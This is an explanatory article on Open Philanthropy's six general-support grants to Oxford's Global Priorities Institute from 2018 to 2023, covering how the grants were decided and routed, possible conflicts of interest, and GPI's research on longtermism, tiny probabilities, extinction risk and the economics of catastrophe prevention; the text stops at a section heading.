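# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, 2018–2025

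## The funder, the institute and the six grants

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. Its philosophers and economists, with psychologists joining later, studied how people with limited resources can do the most good. GPI opened in early 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its largest named funder was Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that listed six general-support grants to the institute between February 2018 and October 2023, totalling $17,626,434. General support is money for an organisation's work as a whole, so GPI chose its own research questions.

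Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, eight months before the first GPI award. Its staff chose grants and Good Ventures paid for most of them, which is why Open Philanthropy wrote of "recommending" a grant. Good Ventures lists the February 2018 award, for instance, in its database under *Global Priorities Institute*. On 18 November 2025, after all six GPI awards, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving (2025), which said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion. The GPI awards total less than 0.5% of that.

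GPI hired its first postdoctoral researchers by the end of 2018 and had 15 full-time researchers three years later, according to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. It also aimed to interest academics elsewhere in its research questions through workshops, visitor programmes and a working-paper series.

### What GPI studied, and why a grantmaker cared

In its report on the academic year 2018–19, the Global Priorities Institute defined global priorities research as the study of what someone should do with a given amount of resources if the aim is to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, which covers its funding of a separate organisation in the same field, describes it as research on "how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible". A charity evaluator might compare two malaria charities, whereas global priorities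 researchers first consider whether the money should go to malaria, farm animals or pandemic prevention, and what standard could be used to compare the three.

Open Philanthropy also had to choose which causes to fund. Coefficient Giving calls this the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and screens causes for importance, neglectedness (how little money they already attract) and tractability (how far more money would help). In 2020–21 GPI ran a pilot project on politics and institutions, which raised the question of whether neglectedness is a good guide at all. The usual case for it assumes diminishing returns, so that the first million dollars in a field does more than the hundredth. But a political campaign may achieve nothing until it crosses a threshold, in which case extra money for a crowded cause could do more than money for a neglected one. Two GPI researchers, Jacob Barrett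 and Loren Fryxell, began a paper on the problem.

Comparisons of this kind usually start from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either save 100 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million. The first option has an expected value of 100 lives. The second has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives, ten times as much, but a 99.9% chance of saving no one. Whether the donor should prefer the gamble is an open question in decision theory.

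Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. GPI's early materials described it more strongly, as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good lie in influencing the very far future, over thousands or even millions of years. Someone could accept that future people matter a great deal and still reject this stronger claim, for example on the grounds that nobody can predict what will help them.

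An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Expected value connects existential risk to longtermism. If extinction would prevent 100 billion future births, then lowering its probability by one in a million is worth 100,000 lives in expectation. Both figures are invented, but the result is proportional to each, and in real cases people have to estimate both on very little evidence.

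GPI settled on longtermism as its main focus by the end of 2018, after Open Philanthropy had made the first award. In 2018–19, every researcher there had at least one project centrally related to longtermism.

### The six awards

Open Philanthropy titled all six awards "General Support" in its grants database. The individual grant pages add the terms, the funding routes and some detail about the grants' purpose.

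| Award date | Amount | Term | Route | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 (£2,410,953) | Five years | Americans for Oxford | Three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not stated | University of Oxford | More early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 (£2,391,333) | Four years | University of Oxford | General support |
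| August 2022 | $2,296,001 (£2,005,206) | Two years | Not stated | General support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 (£2,065,000) | Not stated | Effective Ventures Foundation | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 (£2,395,000), in two grants | Not stated | Effective Ventures Foundation and University of Oxford | Operational costs |
| **Total** | **$17,626,434** | | | |

The first figure includes an August 2019 supplement of unknown size, because Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* page for that award gives only the combined amount. Americans for Oxford, the first intermediary, is a US charity that channels gifts to the university. Effective Ventures Foundation handled the February 2023 money and part of the October 2023 money. It is a charity that housed several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then act on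 it. The foundation's British arm shared premises with GPI.

Dollar amounts are a slightly misleading measure of the later awards because Open Philanthropy set most of them in pounds, and the exchange rate fell from about $1.39 to the pound in June 2021 to about $1.15 in August 2022. The October 2023 award was $255,536 smaller than the June 2021 award in dollars but £3,667 larger in pounds.

The stated purposes also grew vaguer. In 2018 Open Philanthropy listed posts GPI planned to fill and activities it planned to run. By 2023 Open Philanthropy described its support only as money for operational costs, and it used the same phrase for the pair of grants in October, the last it listed for GPI.

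### Why the award dates do not show when GPI spent the money

An award date marks the decision to fund, and the money can arrive years later. GPI received the 2018 award in annual instalments over five years, so some of that money was due after the 2020 and 2021 awards. The June 2021 award covered four years and the August 2022 award covered two, so at least three awards were running at once for part of 2022. A chart by award date would show $5,584,752, almost a third of the total, in 2023, but it would be wrong to read that as a sudden expansion.

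Effective Ventures' accounts give firmer evidence. The British charity kept a restricted fund for GPI, which it could use only to support the institute. The figures below come from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) and its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

| Year to 30 June | Opening balance | Income | Expenditure | Transfers in | Closing balance |
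|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −£963,621 | £2,067,189 | £1,093,369 | £40,000 | £50,199 |
| 2024 | £50,199 | £932,564 | £222,589 | £0 | £760,174 |
| 2025 | £760,174 | −£487,802 | £4,213 | £0 | £268,159 |

The fund was almost a million pounds overdrawn in July 2022. Its income over the next twelve months came within £2,189 of the £2,065,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded through Effective Ventures in February 2023. The charity did not name the fund's donors, but the amounts are so close that the award very probably supplied nearly all of that income. If so, about 47 per cent of the award covered a deficit that dated from before July 2022.

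In June 2024, eight months after the last award, the fund still held £760,174. Its income in the final year was negative, at -£487,802. Effective Ventures records its central charges to projects as reductions in their income, which may explain some of that figure, but the charity did not break it down. One month before GPI closed, £268,159 remained in the fund.

The fund holds only the money that passed through Effective Ventures. Most of the earlier money went through the university or Americans for Oxford, so this is not a full spending history.

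### How Open Philanthropy decided

Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, was the "grant investigator" for the 2018 and 2021 awards. Open Philanthropy placed the 2021 award within its work on "growing the community of people doing research on humanity's long-run future". Beckstead reviewed both grant pages but did not write them. GPI staff also read them before publication.

Open Philanthropy decided the 2020 award through a committee of its own staff and outside advisers, which it was trying out for some of its largest grantees in effective altruism in place of a recommendation from a single programme officer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* page, members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. Open Philanthropy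 averaged the votes. GPI's $3,298,715 therefore depended partly on how members judged the other organisations in the same round, and it may not have been the amount that any one member thought was right.

Averaging makes a decision hard to explain afterwards, and Open Philanthropy made little attempt to do so. On its 2020 page, it refers readers to the "basic pros and cons" in its past write-ups and adds that the committee's aggregated judgments set the amount. But the 2018 GPI write-up contains no pros and cons. It describes the institute, lists the planned uses of the money and places the grant within an interest in supporting effective altruism. The sentence about pros and cons was probably standard text, since it appears word for word on the page for a different grant that the committee handled.

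Open Philanthropy's six pages on GPI contain no forecast of what the institute would produce, no reservations about it and no test by which to judge a renewal. In a longer write-up on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), by contrast, it weighed $1.4 billion in charitable pledges, warned that actual donations would be only a fraction of that, and discussed CEA's cost-effectiveness and funding gap.

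Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating when the ultimate goal is very hard to measure, and that it then relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking. Grants for philosophy and economic theory surely qualify. This would explain the lack of a cost-effectiveness estimate, but not the lack of a qualitative argument, which such a method should produce.

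Open Philanthropy also changed how it labelled the awards. It filed the first three, worth $9,745,681, under "Other Areas", and the last three, worth $7,880,753, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It had closed the committee in February 2022 and given its work to two new teams, one of which was responsible for building the field of global catastrophic risks. The first award with the new label followed in August. Open Philanthropy named no investigator for it and gave as its only reason that the grant "falls within our work on global catastrophic risks". The label probably changed more because of this reorganisation than because of any change at GPI.

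Open Philanthropy ran a separate programme, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but never listed a GPI grant under it. GPI's researchers did come to work on artificial intelligence, but counting the whole $17.6 million as AI safety funding does not match the funder's own classification.

### Beckstead's two roles, and other overlaps

Beckstead also wrote a paper with Teruji Thomas, a philosopher on GPI's staff. "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" was published in the journal *Noûs* in 2024 and concerns how much weight decisions should give to small chances of vast payoffs. GPI's list of publications marks Thomas as staff but does not mark Beckstead as either staff or a research affiliate.

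The two awards that Beckstead investigated come to $6,446,966, or 37 per cent of the total. The paper appeared in 2024, about three years after the second award. Philosophy papers can spend years in drafting and review, so the publication date does not show whether Beckstead and Thomas were already collaborating when that award was made in June 2021. Neither grant page discloses a relationship, and whether there was one to disclose at the time depends on when they began working together.

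The paper shows that Beckstead had done research in GPI's field. Few people could judge work on tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, and someone able to publish on the subject was well placed to tell good research from bad. Such a person was also more likely than an outsider to think the subject worth funding. A shared byline is far from enough to show that GPI paid Beckstead, that the paper affected an award, or that Open Philanthropy steered the institute's conclusions.

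A second overlap involves Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the intermediary for the 2023 awards. The charity disclosed that one trustee, Eli Rose, and one former trustee, Claire Zabel, who resigned in March 2024, worked at Open Philanthropy and had "significant influence" over some of its funding decisions on several of the charity's projects. GPI was an affiliated institute, not one of those projects, and the disclosure does not connect either person with a GPI award. The charity received £39.0 million from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2023, 63 per cent of its income.

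Open Philanthropy funded GPI, supplied most of the income of a charity that also funded GPI, and employed people who sat on that charity's board. Grants between such closely connected organizations call for more published reasoning than grants between unconnected ones, but GPI's grants came with less of it than the CEA grant did.

### Other donors and the shared office

Open Philanthropy initially provided about 45 per cent of the Global Priorities Institute's reported funding. In December 2019 the institute said it had so far received £2.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors, whom it did not name.

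The balance almost certainly shifted after that, since $14.5 million of the six awards came later. It is unclear by how much, because neither GPI's update on 2020–21 nor the history it published on closing breaks income down by donor. With the 2020 award converted at about $1.25 to the pound, the six awards come to some £13.9 million. A rough upper limit for Open Philanthropy's share of this combined money is therefore about 82 per cent, which assumes that private donors gave nothing beyond their first £3 million.

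Effective Ventures is the only other named funder. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2022) reported that it had at times made grants to GPI and to the Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford institute concerned with humanity's long-run prospects. It did not state the amounts. It made the grants "in collaboration with its donors", so some of the money may originally have come from Open Philanthropy, and adding it to the total could count that money twice.

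Open Philanthropy also helped GPI indirectly by funding office space. In February 2020 it recommended two grants totalling $776,271 to the University of Oxford and CEA for a new office. CEA was to share it with GPI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Forethought Foundation, which promoted academic research on global priorities. Good Ventures lists the same two grants. The committee also set the amount of these grants. The $17.6 million excludes them because GPI was not a named recipient and neither funder published a breakdown of the cost.

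GPI finished moving to Trajan House in 2021, which gave its growing staff far more space. The other three organisations also had offices there. Open Philanthropy later recommended another £1.5 million to Effective Ventures for the Future of Humanity Institute's office space in Oxford, which the institute shared with "several other organizations" working on longtermism. GPI fits that description, but Open Philanthropy did not name the organisations.

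## Research on longtermism and decisions under uncertainty

GPI's researchers wrote the standard defence of longtermism and several of the best-known objections to it. They disagreed mostly about how long an action's effects last and how much weight to give a very small chance of affecting a very large future.

### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, and William MacAskill set out the version of longtermism that most later papers discuss. They argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and benefits it much more than the near future. For them, the far future starts roughly 100 years after the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or donor should spend money on doing good, and which career someone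 should choose.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" first estimates the most good that money can do in the near future. Its benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If another way of spending the money does many times more expected good in the far future than bednets do in the near future, the paper's thesis holds for spending decisions.

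The case for longtermism depends heavily on the size of the future population. If humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future people. If it fills the Milky Way with conscious digital minds, there will be 10⁴⁵. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate but think the true expected number must be higher, because the largest scenarios dominate the average. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives. They also consider a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

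The effects of most actions fade, so a large future is not enough to support longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for states of the world that last a very long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and another could arise if a superintelligent AI took control or a dictator used one to stay in power forever. The table gives their estimates of the expected number of lives saved, or the equivalent in value, per $100 spent.

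| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Spaceguard asteroid survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

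"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion per $100. If there would otherwise be 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 would save an expected 100 lives.

On the restricted estimate, spending on AI risk is the only remaining option that saves more lives per dollar than bednets, and the evidence for it is the weakest in the table. The 0.1% risk figure is well below the median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence shows what the spending would achieve. If the risk were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination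 of figures unreasonable, but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. Anyone who sets aside space settlement and digital minds is therefore relying mainly on their judgement about AI.

The argument also requires future welfare to count as much as present welfare, and even a modest annual discount would defeat it. It depends less on the controversial view that creating more happy people makes the world better, because in many AI scenarios a large population will exist either way and safety work would improve their lives.

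Greaves and MacAskill name the cost-effectiveness figures as one of the weakest points in their case. The others are cluelessness (the worry that we have no idea what our actions will do in the long run) and fanaticism (letting tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh any certain, modest good).

### Whether anyone can predict effects on the far future

Cluelessness about the long-term effects of our actions is sometimes harmless. A trip to the shops may change which people exist centuries from now, but so may staying at home. If we have no reason to expect either to turn out better, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Choosing is harder when the evidence is mixed and supports only a range of probabilities. AI safety research, for example, may look better than bednets at one end of the range and worse at the other. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at GPI, argued in "Maximal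 Cluelessness" (2020) that if our uncertainty is this deep, almost any choice may be permissible. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would include their unfavourable AI figures. They are more confident that nobody could reasonably adopt those figures as a single exact estimate.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney assumes that people should assign exact probabilities and maximise expected value, and that value is total welfare. Under these assumptions, if longtermism fails, it must be because we cannot predict or control the far future well enough.

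There is some reason to think we cannot predict the far future. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined towards chance over five years but stayed above it. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts covering more than a century.

Tarsney looks at actions that try to make a persistent difference by moving the world into a better state that then lasts. The world must also have been likely to stay out of that state without the action. Suppose campaigners win a constitutional right. Their influence ends if a later government repeals the right, or once a later government would have introduced it anyway.

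In a simplified model, if the chance each year that some event wipes out such influence is *r*, the chance that the influence lasts *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. If *r* is one in a thousand, the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is about 0.0045%.

The value of a lasting difference also depends on the size of the civilisation it affects. In one of Tarsney's models, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, and the total expected value of the difference is roughly proportional to 1/*r*. In the other, humanity spreads through space in every direction, so the resources within reach grow with the cube of time and the total is roughly proportional to 1/*r*⁴. Cutting *r* to a tenth multiplies the value by about 10 in the first model and about 10,000 in the second.

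The true value of *r* is unknown. Suppose someone is almost certain that it is one in a hundred, but allows a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is one in a million. If humanity expands through space, the payoff at the lower *r* is 10¹⁶ times as large. Even weighted by its one-in-a-trillion probability, the unlikely case contributes 10,000 times as much to the expected value as the near-certain one.

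These figures are invented, but they show why Tarsney reaches a mixed verdict. Accounting for uncertainty makes the expected-value case for longtermism much more robust. But on some plausible views of the world, the case then depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and someone who refuses to act on such probabilities could reasonably reject it.

### The cost of accepting or refusing tiny chances

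In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every rule for ignoring tiny probabilities has a serious drawback, and so does having no rule. The paper grew out of Beckstead's doctoral thesis. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2020 version, so Beckstead was already working with Thomas, a GPI philosopher, before the June 2021 award, which Beckstead investigated for Open Philanthropy.

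"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" begins with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
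|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worthwhile because it multiplies the expected number of years of life by 9.99. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite prize. Expected value theory is reckless whenever value has no upper limit. It then ranks the St Petersburg gamble above every one of the gamble's own possible results. The gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite,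 and whatever someone wins, they would do better to hand it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory ranks some gamble above all of its possible results, unless the theory violates the even more basic principle that an option which turns out at least as well in every case is at least as good.

Reckless theories also lead to an obsession with infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize beats any sure thing, then so does the same chance of an infinite prize. A future society might have to choose between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value. If it followed a reckless theory, it would probably keep spending on the research until it was certain that the research would fail.

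Under a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas test this with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change gives the raffle a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is clearly better. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about this case implies that the final raffle is no better than the original, although every change was an improvement.

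Timid theories can also make a decision depend on distant events that it cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, and enough good things have already happened in remote galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost no value.

The remaining response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone could then approve of every trade while preferring the first ticket to the last. But that person would also pay to swap the last ticket for the first and then start trading again, losing money on every round. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this response, but accept that their argument gives some reason to take it more seriously.

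Beckstead and Thomas leave the paradox unresolved, but they point out that someone who thinks timidity is probably correct may still be unable to avoid recklessness. If people handle uncertainty about moral theories by maximising expected utility, even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes their overall preferences reckless. Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defends fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

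How much this matters to longtermism depends on how small the probabilities are. Greaves and MacAskill observe that people wear helmets and seat belts to avoid risks of about one in a million, and they give $1 billion of AI spending a higher chance, one in 100,000, of preventing catastrophe. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation has only a one-in-ten-billion chance, and they concede that the objection to relying on small probabilities is stronger in that case. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, another GPI working paper, argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

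### Why a high risk of extinction lowers the value of reducing it

David Thorstad directs his objection at people who already accept expected value and total welfare. Writers on existential risk often say both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that a high risk weakens the case for astronomical value.

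The simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, has a constant extinction risk *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives has value *v*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*.

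For example, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2% risk raises the chance by one point and protects a future worth 50 centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century, because the next century brings the same danger.

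Thorstad then tries assumptions that should favor the opposing view. If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk is worth more, but the gain is largest when the risk is low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
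| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century does not help much either. If the risk is 20% per century and every century has the same value, the cut adds only five-ninths of one century's value.

This is a serious problem for the population estimates in Greaves and MacAskill. They note that a 50% chance of having no future would only halve the expected number of future people. That is true of a risk humanity faces once, but a 20% risk that recurs every century leaves an expected future of only four centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 40 billion people, 2,500 times fewer than their restricted estimate. If $100 spent on AI safety still lowered this century's risk by one in a trillion, it would save about 0.05 lives, which is twice as many as $100 spent on bednets, rather than 4,000 times as many.

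Thorstad thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this stage become much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries, including this one, and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 128*v*, compared with 0.1*v* in the simple model, because survivors can expect thousands of safe centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the figure falls to about 3*v*, because humanity would probably not survive it.

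The reply therefore works only if the risk falls soon and stays extremely low for a very long time. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is not well supported and doubts, for instance, that settling space would lower the risk enough.

Critics have answered that Thorstad gives too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right. Someone who gives the three-century version only a 1% chance of being true should still add about 1.3*v* to the value of the action, more than the simple model's entire 0.1*v*. This is a good objection, but the less likely lasting safety is, the more the argument relies on a small chance of an enormous future, which brings back the problem Beckstead and Thomas describe.

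### Criticism from inside GPI and the question of donor influence

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists five key objections to longtermism, and GPI researchers wrote four of them. GPI also helped these criticisms reach a wider audience by publishing Elliott Thornley's summary of Tarsney's paper and Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's. Thorstad signed a guest post on Oxford's practical ethics blog as a GPI researcher.

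Greaves and MacAskill described Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and called the field extremely neglected. They also argued that if no current way of helping the far future beats bednets, funding research to find one might, which is a reason to fund institutes like GPI. Thorstad's argument, if correct, weakens the case for spending on both AI risk and this kind of research. It is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money did not stop GPI's staff from attacking arguments that favoured the funder's priorities.

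A donor can influence a field without influencing anyone's conclusions. Open Philanthropy chose to support an institute interested in longtermism, and both the defenders and the critics there spent years on the subject. With other funding, some of them might have worked on something else. The critics also tended to accept much of the framework. Tarsney and Thorstad both argue from expected value theory and total welfare because longtermists accept those premises. Karri Heikkinen was one exception, arguing in a GPI working paper that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views on which small benefits to many people should not be added up. The published papers cannot show whom GPI decided not to hire or which questions its staff never considered. Hiring records and correspondence with the funder would be better evidence.

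### *Essays on Longtermism*

Oxford University Press published the largest collection of this work, *Essays on Longtermism*, on 2 September 2025, just after GPI closed. It has an introduction and 30 further chapters. Greaves, one of longtermism's main defenders, edited it with Jacob Barrett and with Thorstad, one of its main critics. The book is free to read, and its library record lists the University of Oxford as the funder.

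The book reprints the case for strong longtermism and follows it with several challenges. Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt examine the prospects for forecasting the far future, the problem Tarsney raised. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. In *Summary thread*, Toby Tremlett (2025) invited contributors to introduce their chapters online as part of a competition for written replies to the book.

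In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for longtermism supports only a minimal version, on which a few risks to the far future deserve much more money than they now get. In their view, it does not establish that effects on the far future should settle nearly all decisions, or that they would still do so once other people had spent heavily on those risks. Greaves and MacAskill had already said in 2021 that they were unsure whether strong longtermism would remain true if the world spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

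## Research on artificial intelligence and the economics of catastrophe

### How AI entered the research agenda

In February 2019 the Global Priorities Institute published a research agenda in two parts, one on longtermism and one on how to choose between causes in general. The institute expected longtermism to remain the main focus of its own research for at least two years. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) updated the document and was still the core agenda when the institute's philosophers wrote a supplement on AI in or soon after 2023.

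In the supplement *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Priorities Institute's philosophers called AI "a new focus area for us". They wanted research on extinction, on dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, and on how AI might make the world far better. They were as interested in careful arguments against the risks as in arguments for them. They also thought someone could worry about AI without being a longtermist, and cited an ordinary cost-benefit argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley.

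On 29 November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute announced separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has a separate section on AI, and longtermism is now one part of the section on the long-term future. According to a footnote, the old heading, "the longtermism paradigm", was confusing because longtermism is also the name of a specific view.

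The Global Priorities Institute justified its new psychology agenda by arguing that decisions about AI, pandemics and nuclear conflict depend on human psychology. One reader objected that institutions, politics and culture matter much more, and that psychology should perhaps make up 5–20% of an effort to understand such decisions. A GPI psychologist replied that people's beliefs and values affect how they behave within institutions, but agreed that psychology was only one angle.

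GPI's closing list of publications has 34 different papers under the headings on AI and digital minds. All but one were published in 2023 or later or were still forthcoming. Some had existed as drafts for years, including Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey on economic growth under transformative AI, which dates from 2020.

### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that longtermism is a poor guide for democratic governments. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would not tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley therefore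 ask how much a government should spend if future generations do not matter at all.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

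Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccine research, protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and AI safety research. They assume it would cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
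|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

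The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which US agencies estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

Most of these choices are cautious. The Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million per life, and 7% is the highest discount rate in official use. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which raises the benefits to more than five times the costs. If $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate are used as well, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

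The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest step, because no catastrophe of this size has happened and the estimate rests on judgement. At the cautious values, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Even if the package as a whole is worth its cost, some items in it may not be. AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion and would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The pathogen-monitoring network would cost about $122 billion, so its chance of preventing one would have to be 12 times as high.

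The evidence for the pandemic measures is better. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures would pass the test anyway and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk. A second measure that halves the second chance then removes only a quarter of a point.

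Refuges for rebuilding civilisation are an exception, since they would save few people alive today. But if Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for them, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. This argument partly answers people who think extinction is especially bad for reasons other than the number of deaths. It is a weaker answer to the practical objection that cost-benefit tests persuade civil servants but don't interest voters.

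### Why faster growth might lower the total risk

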